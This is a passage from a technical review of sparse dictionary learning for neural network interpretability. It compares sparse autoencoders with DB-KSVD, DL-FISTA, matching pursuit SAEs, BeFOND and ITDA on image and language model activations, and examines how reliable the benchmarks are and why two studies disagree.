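Valentin and colleagues repeated the comparison on DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. They took one activation for each of about 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. DINOv2-S activations have 384 dimensions and DINOv2-B activations have 768. Both dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, and the SAE was a TopK SAE. In this test, matching pursuit found the codes for both dictionaries, so any differences come from the atoms.

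| Model | k | Variance explained: DB-KSVD | SAE | Sparse probing: DB-KSVD | SAE | Autointerpretability: DB-KSVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 16 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.796 | 0.781 |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.875 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.817 | 0.723 |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| DINOv2-B | 16 | 0.765 | 0.747 | 0.846 | 0.924 | 0.804 | 0.794 |
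| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.817 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.874 | 0.833 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

DB-KSVD explained more variance in every case. On the small model at k = 64, it left 5.8% of the variance unexplained, while the SAE's dictionary left 13.4%. Some of this advantage may come from negative coefficients, which made up about half of DB-KSVD's non-zero entries but only about 5% of the SAE's.

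The SAE scored higher than DB-KSVD in every comparison on sparse probing when a single atom was used to recognise each ImageNet category. With five atoms per category, its lead shrank to 0.013 or less. DB-KSVD's dictionary therefore contains most of the information about the categories but spreads it over more atoms. Someone who wants one atom per concept would prefer the SAE's dictionary, despite its higher error.

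DB-KSVD scored higher on autointerpretability, the reverse of the result on Gemma, but the two tests differ a great deal. For images, a model described what an atom's eight most strongly activating images had in common. The score was the rank correlation between how well other images matched this description and how strongly they activated the atom. The SAE's activations were also computed with a solver that wasn't used to train its atoms, which may have made them harder to describe.

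An undated project summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports a much larger gap on vision transformers, where the same K-SVD algorithm recovered about two thirds of the signal and the SAE only a sixth. The SAEs in the table explained between 74 and 87% of the variance, so the SAE in the Stanford project was probably a weak baseline.

### What a tie can prove

Valentin and colleagues write that the similar scores on SAEBench may mean that both methods are "close to the theoretical limits given the problem size". The strength of this argument depends on how surprising a tie would be if neither method were close to optimal, and it might not be surprising, for several reasons.

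Both methods minimise squared error with sparse codes. Dorrell analyses this objective without an encoder and finds that it alone determines much of the structure of the best dictionaries, so any two methods that minimise it fairly well should share some strengths and faults. The Matryoshka results support this explanation. Nested groups reduced DB-KSVD's absorption but slightly lowered its loss recovered, and Bussmann and colleagues report less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction for SAEs. Changing the objective moved the scores in the same direction under both kinds of optimisation. It also raised some of them, so the plain versions had not reached the highest scores possible with that number of atoms.

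A good objective value doesn't guarantee the right atoms either. Tang and colleagues show an SAE that reconstructs four planted features almost perfectly, although none of its atoms matches any of them. This can happen only if the code can combine several atoms to reconstruct one feature. If each code used only one atom, that atom would have to point along the feature it reconstructs.

The two methods could also have stopped at different local optima of similar quality. K-SVD stops when changing any one atom and its coefficients together no longer reduces the error. There, the gradient of the error with respect to the atoms is also zero, so gradient descent with the codes held fixed would not change the dictionary. Many different dictionaries may satisfy this condition. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random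 starts share only about 30% of their features. If two runs of one method can differ that much, similar scores from two methods are weak evidence that either has found the best solution.

On synthetic data, SAEs can explain the same share of the variance while learning very different dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder version of its test with 3,200 planted features, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered between 7 and 9%. Someone who saw only the explained variance might have concluded that all four were close to a limit.

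A direct test on Gemma would start DB-KSVD from a trained SAE's dictionary. In small synthetic problems, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classical updates improved SAE dictionaries until they reached the same optimum as updates from a random start. If DB-KSVD barely lowered the error of a Gemma SAE, the SAE's dictionary would be near a local optimum. Matching the atoms of the SAE and DB-KSVD dictionaries would then show whether both methods had found the same optimum.

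SAEBench may also not be sensitive enough to distinguish good dictionaries from better ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured how much a single SAE's scores vary when the benchmark is rerun with a different random seed, and calculated how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be reliable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values, all on the same layer of Gemma. Together, these results give an idea of how much room SAEBench leaves for a better dictionary to score reliably higher.

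| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerpretability | 0.016 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.035 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On sparse probing, a normal SAE and a partly random one differ by less than the noise in a single comparison. Karvonen and colleagues also found that SAE scores on this measure fall within a narrow range, though all are well above the 0.65 that a probe gets from a single coordinate of the activation. RAVEL scores are very repeatable, but the partly random SAE scored slightly higher than the normal one.

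SCR has a more serious problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran tests with planted features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect dictionary with perfect codes. In the same tests, sparse probing with 16 atoms was above 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the average cosine between their atoms and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. We should therefore expect a tie on measures like these whether or not the dictionaries are nearly optimal. On Gemma, DB-KSVD clearly lost on autointerpretability, which was less noisy than most of the other measures.

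On the image models, where explained variance left more room for differences, DB-KSVD did better than the SAE's dictionary, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the problem. We can estimate that difficulty by taking the rough number of dimensions needed to recover the codes, 2k ln(m/k) by the earlier formula, and dividing it by the number available. When this ratio was below 0.5, DB-KSVD left 7 to 21% less variance unexplained than the SAE's dictionary. At ratios of 0.7 to 0.8 it left 25 to 34% less, and at 1.4, on the small model with k = 64, it left 57% less.

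For Gemma, the ratio is never above 0.4, so by this pattern the two dictionaries should differ only modestly. The pattern comes from six results on two related models, and negative coefficients may account for part of it. But it suggests that the near-tie on Gemma could reflect an easy setting where the choice of algorithm matters little, and that it may not carry over to lower-dimensional activations or less sparse codes. Pythia-160M would be a better test because its ratio is about 0.8 with 4,096 atoms and k = 80. If the pattern holds for language models, the same solver should leave clearly less variance unexplained with DB-KSVD's atoms than with an SAE's.

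## Other iterative methods trained on real activations

Researchers have trained several iterative methods besides DB-KSVD on real activations, with mixed results. Solving for each code separately often improves reconstruction, but it hasn't reliably produced atoms that match concepts better. The strongest results so far come from an October 2026 method that also changes the dictionary update.

### Probing DL-FISTA's codes

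DL-FISTA recovered small planted dictionaries much better than SAEs did, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran it on activations from two language models. Since the true atoms of these activations are unknown, they measured how well a probe could classify texts from the codes. They used eight text datasets, with labels such as the profession in a short biography or the sentiment of a product review. For each dataset, they trained one probe on the codes and another on the raw activations, then tested both on new texts.

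| Model | Atoms | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and made about a fifth fewer errors overall. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points, and it did worse than them on two datasets. On Pythia, it led both the SAE and the raw activations by 0.17 points.

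A lead of 0.17 points is hard to distinguish from random variation. The scores are averages over three random seeds, and on Pythia the raw-activation score had a standard deviation of 0.16 points between seeds. The eight test sets for Pythia contain 8,000 examples in total, so 0.17 points is about 14 examples. The Gemma scores varied less, but the runs probably shared their test texts, because on one dataset the raw-activation probe had the same accuracy with every seed. If so, the reported errors don't include variation from the choice of test texts.

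The lead over the TopK SAE on Gemma is more reliable, but it doesn't show that DL-FISTA learned better atoms. The probe can combine all 16,384 coefficients, so it measures how much usable information a code keeps, not whether single atoms match concepts. The codes may also differ in sparsity, because DL-FISTA controls it with an L1 penalty and the SAE with a fixed k, and a code with more active atoms usually keeps more information.

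The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, about 24 per atom. DB-KSVD used 2.6 million, and SAEs often train on hundreds of millions. An SAE trained on so little data is a weak baseline, yet it matched the raw activations on this test, which may mean that almost any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions would do well on it. Computing time was probably not the reason for using so little data. In synthetic tests, DL-FISTA took about as long as an SAE for dictionaries of up to 1,000 atoms and as much as 6,000 seconds for larger ones, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that computing time was not an obstacle on real activations.

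The tie on Pythia reproduces a well-known negative result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes on SAE codes do not beat probes on raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the SAEs also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. The result disappointed people who had hoped that having a separate atom for each concept would make classification easier.

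Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the SAEs rather than the idea of sparse coding. A code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information than the activation does, but a good nonlinear solver could put that information in a form a linear probe can use. They expect this to help mainly on new combinations of concepts, which these eight datasets don't test. They know of no public benchmark for natural text that withholds known combinations from training. On familiar kinds of text, DL-FISTA's advantage over raw activations is so small that the practical conclusion of Kantamneni and colleagues still holds.

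### A larger encoder and LCA on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues looked at single atoms instead. They trained three methods on 768-dimensional activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each method learned 16,896 atoms. The three were an ordinary ReLU SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer of 8,448 units in its encoder, and a method that found its codes with LCA, the solver in which active atoms suppress overlapping ones.

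The interpretability scores come from an autointerpretability test like SAEBench's, run on 500 random atoms from each dictionary, with GPT-4o as both describer and judge. The describer received the ten tokens that activated an atom most strongly and the output tokens that the atom most promotes and suppresses. The score is the F1 of the judge's predictions on at least ten new examples.

| Method | Relative squared error | Active atoms | Dead atoms | Median F1 |
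|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| SAE with a two-layer encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder reached a lower error than the ordinary SAE with fewer active atoms, and its atoms were much easier to explain. This counts against the worry that a stronger encoder would find unnatural features, although an atom can be easy to describe even if it plays no part in the model's computation. But the two-layer encoder is also much larger, with about 149 million weights compared with 13 million in the ordinary one.

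The F1 score depends on when an atom activates, so it tests the encoder and the dictionary together. The two-layer encoder may have learned better atoms, as it did on the small synthetic problem described earlier, or it may only have activated similar atoms more accurately. O'Neill and colleagues don't have an explanation for the gap. They also warn that judging an atom only by its strongest activations can be misleading.

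Their significance test is either wrong or incompletely reported. They report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, but with one score for each of 1,500 atoms, the statistic can't exceed 1,499. They may have counted several scores per atom as independent, which would exaggerate the significance. The gap of 0.23 between medians is still large enough to take seriously.

LCA's results are weak evidence about classical sparse coding. Its error was 15% higher than the ordinary SAE's, but it used about half as many atoms, so it might have had the lower error at equal sparsity. The number of atoms is also uncertain, because none of LCA's coefficients was exactly zero after 100 gradient steps, and the figure of 18.6 counts only those above 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they had not optimised LCA for an experiment of this size, and they think poor training probably explains its low interpretability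 score.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a classical solver into the SAE. Their matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) has no separate encoder weights. It runs a set number of pursuit steps with the current dictionary, reconstructs the activation from the chosen atoms, and adjusts the atoms by gradient descent. The gradient passes back through all the steps, so training accounts for how each atom changes the residual for later steps. K-SVD, by contrast, holds the supports fixed while it updates the atoms.

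The design is intended for hierarchical concepts. Earlier research on language models suggests that the direction for a general concept tends to be perpendicular to the directions for its special cases, while the special cases overlap with one another. After each pursuit step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, so the next atom is likely to be nearly perpendicular to it as well. It might be, for example, a special case of the concept that the solver has just subtracted.

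Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 planted concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three children under each of three parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tilted the children's atoms towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parent and child atoms apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true directions didn't have. The MP-SAE recovered both relationships when siblings overlapped a little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly.

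They then trained MP-SAEs on four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. At the same sparsity, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs on all four models. It also performed better when the number of atoms per code changed after training. Adding pursuit steps always lowered its error, while increasing k could raise a TopK SAE's error. The MP-SAE's steady decrease in error follows from the algorithm, so it is not evidence of better atoms.

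Across the full dictionary, the MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms that were active together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues measured this with the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others. DB-KSVD's near-duplicate atoms fit the same pattern, since matching pursuit also rarely uses them together.

Another experiment used CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. Atoms of ordinary SAEs mostly activated on only one of the two, whereas many of the MP-SAE's atoms activated on both. Costa and colleagues conclude that these atoms represent shared concepts. But their score compares only an atom's average activation on images with its average on captions, so an atom that activated on dogs in images and on cities in captions could also get a balanced score.

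On a language model, the MP-SAE's lower error did not come with better features. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (December 2025), Chanin, one of the creators of SynthSAEBench, trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens. Chanin compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that used the same number of active atoms, either 85 or 265. The MP-SAEs explained more variance in every case, but they did worse on more than 140 probing datasets, whether the probe could use one atom or 16, and had much more feature absorption.

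Chanin suggests that the MP-SAE may lower its error through absorption, because a more expressive encoder is better at using absorption to save non-zero entries. Better inference doesn't always increase absorption, since ISTA steps mostly reduced it when Sun and colleagues used them with a frozen dictionary. In an MP-SAE, however, the atoms also adapt to the solver during training.

The size of the problem may explain why Costa and colleagues saw the opposite. Their synthetic data had only 20 concepts, while Gemma probably has far more features than 32,000 atoms can represent. SynthSAEBench also has more features than atoms, and the MP-SAE did badly there too.

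Training an MP-SAE took about a day on one graphics processor, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE, because each pursuit step required as much computation as a full encoder pass. Without a cap on the number of steps, training could take more than 100 hours. A version with exactly 85 steps per activation trained more than three times as fast as the version with an adaptive stopping point, and it explained slightly more variance. Chanin, who calls the analysis informal, wouldn't recommend MP-SAEs as a first choice for interpretability work.

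### Natural gradients and rare atoms

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026, changes both halves of dictionary learning. It has no encoder and treats each atom as either on or off. An activation is then the sum of the atoms that are on, plus noise, and an atom's length determines how much it contributes. For each activation, BeFOND estimates the probability rᵢ that atom i is on and refines these estimates over about ten steps. If the noise has variance 1 in every dimension, the log odds uᵢ, from which rᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ)), change according to

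duᵢ/dt = ⟨dᵢ, y⟩ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩rⱼ − β(uᵢ − bᵢ).

The first two terms favour atoms that fit the activation. The sum subtracts what other atoms already explain. The last term pulls uᵢ back towards the prior log odds bᵢ, with strength β. The structure resembles LCA's but uses probabilities instead of thresholded coefficients.

Suppose two atoms have length 4 and a cosine of 0.5, each is on half the time, β is 1, and the activation is exactly d₁. Atom 2's overlap with d₁ adds 8 to its log odds and the second term subtracts 8, so without the sum its probability would stay at 50%. With the sum, atom 2's log odds fall by 8 as atom 1's probability rises to nearly 1, which lowers atom 2's probability to about 0.03%.

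The dictionary update deals with another problem, the slow learning of rare atoms. An ordinary gradient step, averaged over the data, changes an atom in proportion to how often it is active, so an atom active once in 10,000 activations learns about 1,000 times more slowly than one active once in ten. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, only partly corrects this. In a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues, the slowest part of the dictionary would still learn at least 32 times (roughly the square root of 1,000) more slowly than the fastest in this case.

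The size of a natural gradient step is measured by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its parameters. For the dictionary, the step multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often each atom is on and how often each pair is on together. Rare and common atoms then learn at the same rate. A full step is essentially the method of optimal directions, with probabilities as the codes. The proof holds the codes fixed and assumes that the atoms' expected frequencies match their actual ones, so it doesn't guarantee good results from training as a whole.

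On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered the planted atoms better than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. Its lead grew as the number of dimensions fell and the features overlapped more, the same conditions under which the MP-SAE's recovery declined. Removing BeFOND's suppression between atoms made its recovery worse. In another test, with dictionaries of 16,384 atoms, one for every planted feature, BeFOND was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features.

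The main test on real activations used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and several baselines on 50 million tokens, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. They also tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google trained on up to 8 billion tokens. The table gives results for the largest dictionaries. The accuracy is for a probe that could use only one atom, averaged over 113 tasks.

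| Method | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 50 million | 0.774 | Below 0.748 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | Not quoted | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is about 20 times the smallest difference that an earlier study of the benchmark found reliable. Its lead in probing is modest, and the differences between methods were smaller with five atoms per probe. Larger dictionaries helped BeFOND more than they helped the SAEs. Its one-atom probing accuracy rose by 1.8 points from the smallest dictionary to the largest, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

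Lack of data probably doesn't explain why the SAEs did worse. Gemma Scope was trained on 160 times as many tokens as BeFOND and still scored lower on both measures, and BeFOND matched its probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens. Gemma Scope used activations without the rescaling, so it differed from BeFOND in more than method, but the other SAEs used the same rescaled activations as BeFOND.

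The baseline in the last row of the table best separates the effect of inference from that of dictionary learning. Like BeFOND, it solves for each code iteratively, with 20 steps instead of ten, but it updates its atoms with Adam. It did worse than the ordinary SAEs, so iterative inference alone was not enough to beat them, and the natural gradient update may account for much of BeFOND's advantage.

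These scores show that SAEs of these types fall short of the best features that a dictionary of the same size can provide, at least as RAVEL measures them. They don't show how close an SAE comes to solving the dictionary learning problem defined at the start, because BeFOND optimises a different objective, with atoms that are on or off, and the comparison measures feature quality rather than reconstruction error at a fixed k. BeFOND needs more computation per token than an SAE, which offsets some of what it saves in data.

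### Dictionaries of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) left out the dictionary update altogether in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. ITDA starts with a few common activations as its atoms, then tries to reconstruct each new activation by matching pursuit. If the squared error is above a set threshold, it scales the activation to unit length and adds it to the dictionary. Once added, an atom never changes direction. K-SVD's replacement rule also turns badly reconstructed activations into atoms, but K-SVD then refines them.

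Each atom is labeled with the text and token that produced it. In a dictionary of 17,939 atoms for Llama 3.1 70B, one atom comes from the word "surprising" and responds to expressions of surprise. But the labels can mislead. Another atom comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, and it responds to offers of help rather than to the word itself.

ITDA needs about 1% of the data and training time that an SAE needs. It reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, and building a dictionary for GPT-2 Small took about eight minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, once they had collected the activations.

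On two Pythia models, ITDA generally recovered more of the language model's loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues report that it is often comparable to ReLU SAEs on interpretability measures but falls behind recent SAEs. They don't recommend it as a general replacement where good SAEs already exist.

The Pythia result suggests that a dictionary can score reasonably well on loss recovered even if its atoms are only selected from stored activations and not trained further. The choice of directions still matters, because the DeepMind team's solver did very badly with a random dictionary. Stored activations at least point in directions that the model uses. ITDA also benefits from matching pursuit and negative coefficients, while the SAEs in the comparison used their own encoders. ITDA's atoms may therefore be worse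 than a ReLU SAE's even where its score is better.

The gap between ITDA and TopK SAEs on Pythia, and the larger one on Gemma, show that training the atoms helps. ITDA's solver works on each activation separately, but on Gemma this did not make up for its untrained atoms. Running the same solver on both dictionaries would show how much of the SAE's advantage comes from its atoms. The SAE's advantage would probably be larger in that comparison than in the published scores.

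## Matching the conditions, and why two main studies disagree

Valentin and colleagues scaled K-SVD up to language models and concluded that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on planted dictionaries and concluded that the learned atoms "point in substantially wrong directions". The conditions differed so much that both groups could be right about what they measured. The largest difference is in the amount of data.

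### How often each atom appears in the data

A method can learn an atom only from activations that contain it. With n samples, k active atoms per sample and m atoms, the average atom appears in nk/m samples. The table gives this number, the uses per atom, for the main experiments in both studies. The planted data come from Barin-Pacela and colleagues.

| Experiment | Samples | Atoms | k | Uses per atom |
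|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-KSVD on Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 million | 4,096 | 20 | 12,800 |
| DB-KSVD on Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 million | 16,384 | 20 | 3,200 |
| SAEBench's SAEs on Gemma-2-2B | 500 million | 4,096 | 20 | 2.4 million |
| Planted data, varying size | 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| Planted data, varying size | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Planted data, varying size | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Planted data, varying amount | 100 to 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 10,000 |

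The comparison of dictionary sizes and the encoder swap both used 5,000 samples regardless of the number of atoms, so larger dictionaries had less data per atom. Only a separate experiment, with 100 atoms, varied the amount of data.

DL-FISTA's results are consistent across the two experiments. With 100 atoms, its MCC was about 0.5 at 10 uses per atom and 0.98 at 100 uses. When the dictionary grew but the number of samples didn't, DL-FISTA did well up to 500 atoms (100 uses per atom) and failed at 5,000 atoms (10 uses per atom). Lack of data could explain most of its failure on large dictionaries. Rerunning the 5,000-atom test with 50,000 samples would restore 100 uses per atom.

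With 5,000 samples and 5,000 atoms, the true dictionary isn't the best solution to the training problem. A dictionary could instead consist of the samples themselves, as Tillmann pointed out for the general case. Each code would then need one atom instead of ten. Its single coefficient would average just over a third of the sum of the ten true ones, so the L1 penalty would be lower too. A perfect optimiser would therefore have failed this test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that the SAE dictionaries never converged at this size, so the SAEs probably didn't memorise the samples.

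Lack of data doesn't fully explain the SAEs' low scores. With 100 atoms and 100,000 samples, each atom was used about 10,000 times, close to DB-KSVD's 12,800, and the SAEs still had an MCC of at most 0.45. At that size, though, the TopK SAE's atoms were nearly right, so most of its errors probably came from its encoder, and the ReLU SAE had a very weak sparsity penalty. The larger tests by Choi and colleagues are better evidence that SAEs learn wrong atoms. In their largest dictionary, each atom was used about 4,900 times, and SAEs missed most of the atoms that an encoder-free method found in the same samples.

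Even those SAEs may have trained too little. An SAE adjusts its atoms in small gradient steps, whereas K-SVD refits each atom completely in every round. Choi and colleagues went through their data five times, so each atom appeared in about 24,000 training examples, a hundredth as many as for the SAEs in SAEBench. Comparing the methods on equal data favours the classical ones, but comparing them at equal computing time may favour SAEs.

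### One atom for two directions

K-SVD can give an atom positive or negative coefficients, while the usual SAE encoders allow only positive ones. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of an axis that runs from male to female, or from negative to positive sentiment. A signed code needs one atom for the whole axis, but a non-negative code loses one end unless it has two atoms pointing in opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls using two atoms this way sign splitting.

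Any signed code over m atoms can be rewritten as a non-negative code over 2m atoms (the originals and their negatives) with the same number of non-zero entries. Allowing signs can therefore be equivalent to having up to twice as many atoms. If DB-KSVD used this freedom fully, an SAE would need 8,192 atoms to match its 4,096.

About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative in the image tests, against 5% for the SAE's dictionary with the same solver. This doesn't necessarily mean that DB-KSVD often uses atoms in both directions. Flipping the sign of an atom and all its coefficients leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and DB-KSVD starts from random atoms, so half of its atoms could end up with mostly negative coefficients even if each served only one direction. The SAE's 5% is closer to a measure of real two-way use, because training with non-negative codes orients its atoms. Valentin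 and colleagues don't report the comparable figure for DB-KSVD, which is the share of negative coefficients after flipping every atom whose coefficients are mostly negative.

The DB-KSVD paper describes flipping atoms that pointed in their rarer direction before testing autointerpretability on images, but doesn't mention this step for Gemma. If it was left out there, SAEBench would have described about half of the atoms by their rarer direction. Along with the near-duplicate atoms, this might explain why DB-KSVD scored lower than SAEs on autointerpretability for Gemma but higher for images.

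Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of signs directly. They planted 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per sample and coefficients that were negative half the time. They trained several SAEs from different random seeds on 82 million samples each, or about 800,000 uses per atom, then matched the atoms of each pair of SAEs and averaged the cosines. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.606. AbsTopK SAEs, which keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, scored 0.935 and had a lower squared error (0.318, compared with 0.447). The score measures agreement between runs, which is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the planted atoms. The setup is close to the worst case for non-negative codes, since the TopK SAEs had half the atoms they needed to represent both signs.

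On activations from Pythia-160M, signs mattered much less. Agreement between runs rose from 0.813 to 0.873, and the error rose slightly, from 0.166 to 0.177. The pattern was the same for the image model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues note that the higher error conflicts with earlier work on AbsTopK, and they suspect that differences in training explain the conflict.

Different rules about negative coefficients can't explain why the two main studies disagree, because matching the rules would probably widen the disagreement. DB-KSVD could use negative coefficients and still only tied with the better SAEs on most of SAEBench, so SAEs would probably look better there if both methods followed the same rule. The coefficients planted by Barin-Pacela and colleagues were never negative, so non-negative SAEs had the right restriction and still did badly.

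### Sparsity penalties, SAE types and tuning

The weak penalty Barin-Pacela and colleagues used to train their SAEs matters more. The ten true coefficients add up to about 5, so the SAE's penalty on a correct code was about 0.0005, less than a thousandth of the activation's squared length. Almost any reduction in error, however small, therefore outweighed the penalty for using an extra atom. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained the SAEs in SAEBench with six target values of k, from 20 to 640, so Valentin and colleagues could compare SAEs and DB-KSVD at similar sparsity.

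The two studies also use "SAE" for different methods. The benchmark includes seven types, and the claim that SAEs find strong solutions rests on the best of them. In small planted dictionaries, the clearest cases of wrong atoms come from ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with the weak penalty, rather than from the TopK SAE, which needs no penalty.

The amount of tuning can reverse a result. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training procedure, the ReLU SAEs in SAEBench went from showing little feature absorption to showing the most of any type. Nelson and colleagues found that the error and the agreement between runs depended heavily on training details. Their recipe initialises the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder and adds a loss term that keeps atoms from dying. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave all their SAEs identical optimiser settings, which can suit one type much better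 than another. Their JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data, which suggests a training problem more than a limit of the architecture.

### Which encoder produces the codes

On SAEBench, the SAEs used their own encoders and DB-KSVD used matching pursuit, so those scores reflect both the atoms and the encoder. Nelson and colleagues came closest to separating these two effects. They encoded the same activations with each SAE's own encoder and then with OMP, and measured how far two runs agreed on the support by dividing the number of atoms that both codes use by the number that either uses. The multi-step SAE in the table has signed codes, a penalty on overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together, and an encoder with five trained solver steps, much like LISTA.

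| Activations | SAE | Agreement with own encoder | Agreement with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, random atoms | TopK | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Planted, random atoms | AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Planted, random atoms | Multi-step | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Multi-step | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On planted data, the AbsTopK SAE learned a fairly consistent dictionary that its own encoder couldn't use well. With 40 atoms per code, a score of 0.487 means two runs shared about 26 of them, and 0.914 means about 38. The multi-step encoder closed this gap, and agreement between atoms rose to 0.999. Its squared error on noiseless data was 0.001, so it had probably found the planted atoms. Gradient descent can evidently learn a dictionary of this size when the encoder is good enough.

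On Pythia-160M, OMP made the supports less consistent. Where several atoms fit an activation almost equally well, a small difference between two dictionaries can change which atom OMP chooses, and so change its later choices. The multi-step SAE had the lowest error, 0.148, but its atoms were less consistent between runs than those of a plain TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the remaining obstacle, but real activations may instead have many nearly equivalent sparse codes, with a better search finding more of them. In either case, using one strong solver for every dictionary isn't neutral, so a fair comparison also needs to test every dictionary with a one-pass encoder.

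### Benchmark scores and true atoms

A method can score well on a task without recovering the features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw this when they trained a linear map to predict the true coefficients from the activations. As the number of atoms grew, the map's MCC fell to 0.07, yet one of its outputs could still rank a sample with the test label above one without it about 93% of the time.

SAEBench scores are least informative when the dictionaries are similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared how different measures rank the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, so the measures ranked the variants almost independently. On several measures, including one-atom sparse probing, a different SAE scored best with each of three training seeds. SCR scores with 500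 atoms fell during training. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly.

Nelson and colleagues found a similar insensitivity on Pythia-160M. Their four types of SAE all scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing, although agreement between atoms ranged from 0.797 to 0.873. They also suspect that SCR favours non-negative codes, because a coefficient of zero means "absent" in a non-negative code but is the middle of the axis in a signed one.

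### How both conclusions can hold

The planted problem was also harder for any solver. By the rough formula used earlier, recovering the codes required nearly all the available dimensions in the main planted tests, but at most 40% for Gemma-2-2B. When the planted study added dimensions in tests with 50 to 200 atoms, the SAEs' MCC still levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, while FISTA with the true dictionary became nearly perfect. But a low MCC can come from the encoder or a weak penalty as well as from the atoms.

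Valentin and colleagues find that SAEs match another approximate method on benchmark scores, in a setting where sparse inference is fairly easy and each atom is used thousands of times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the learned atoms with the true ones, in a setting where sparse inference is barely possible and there is almost no data for large dictionaries. An SAE could pass the first test and fail the second without any contradiction.

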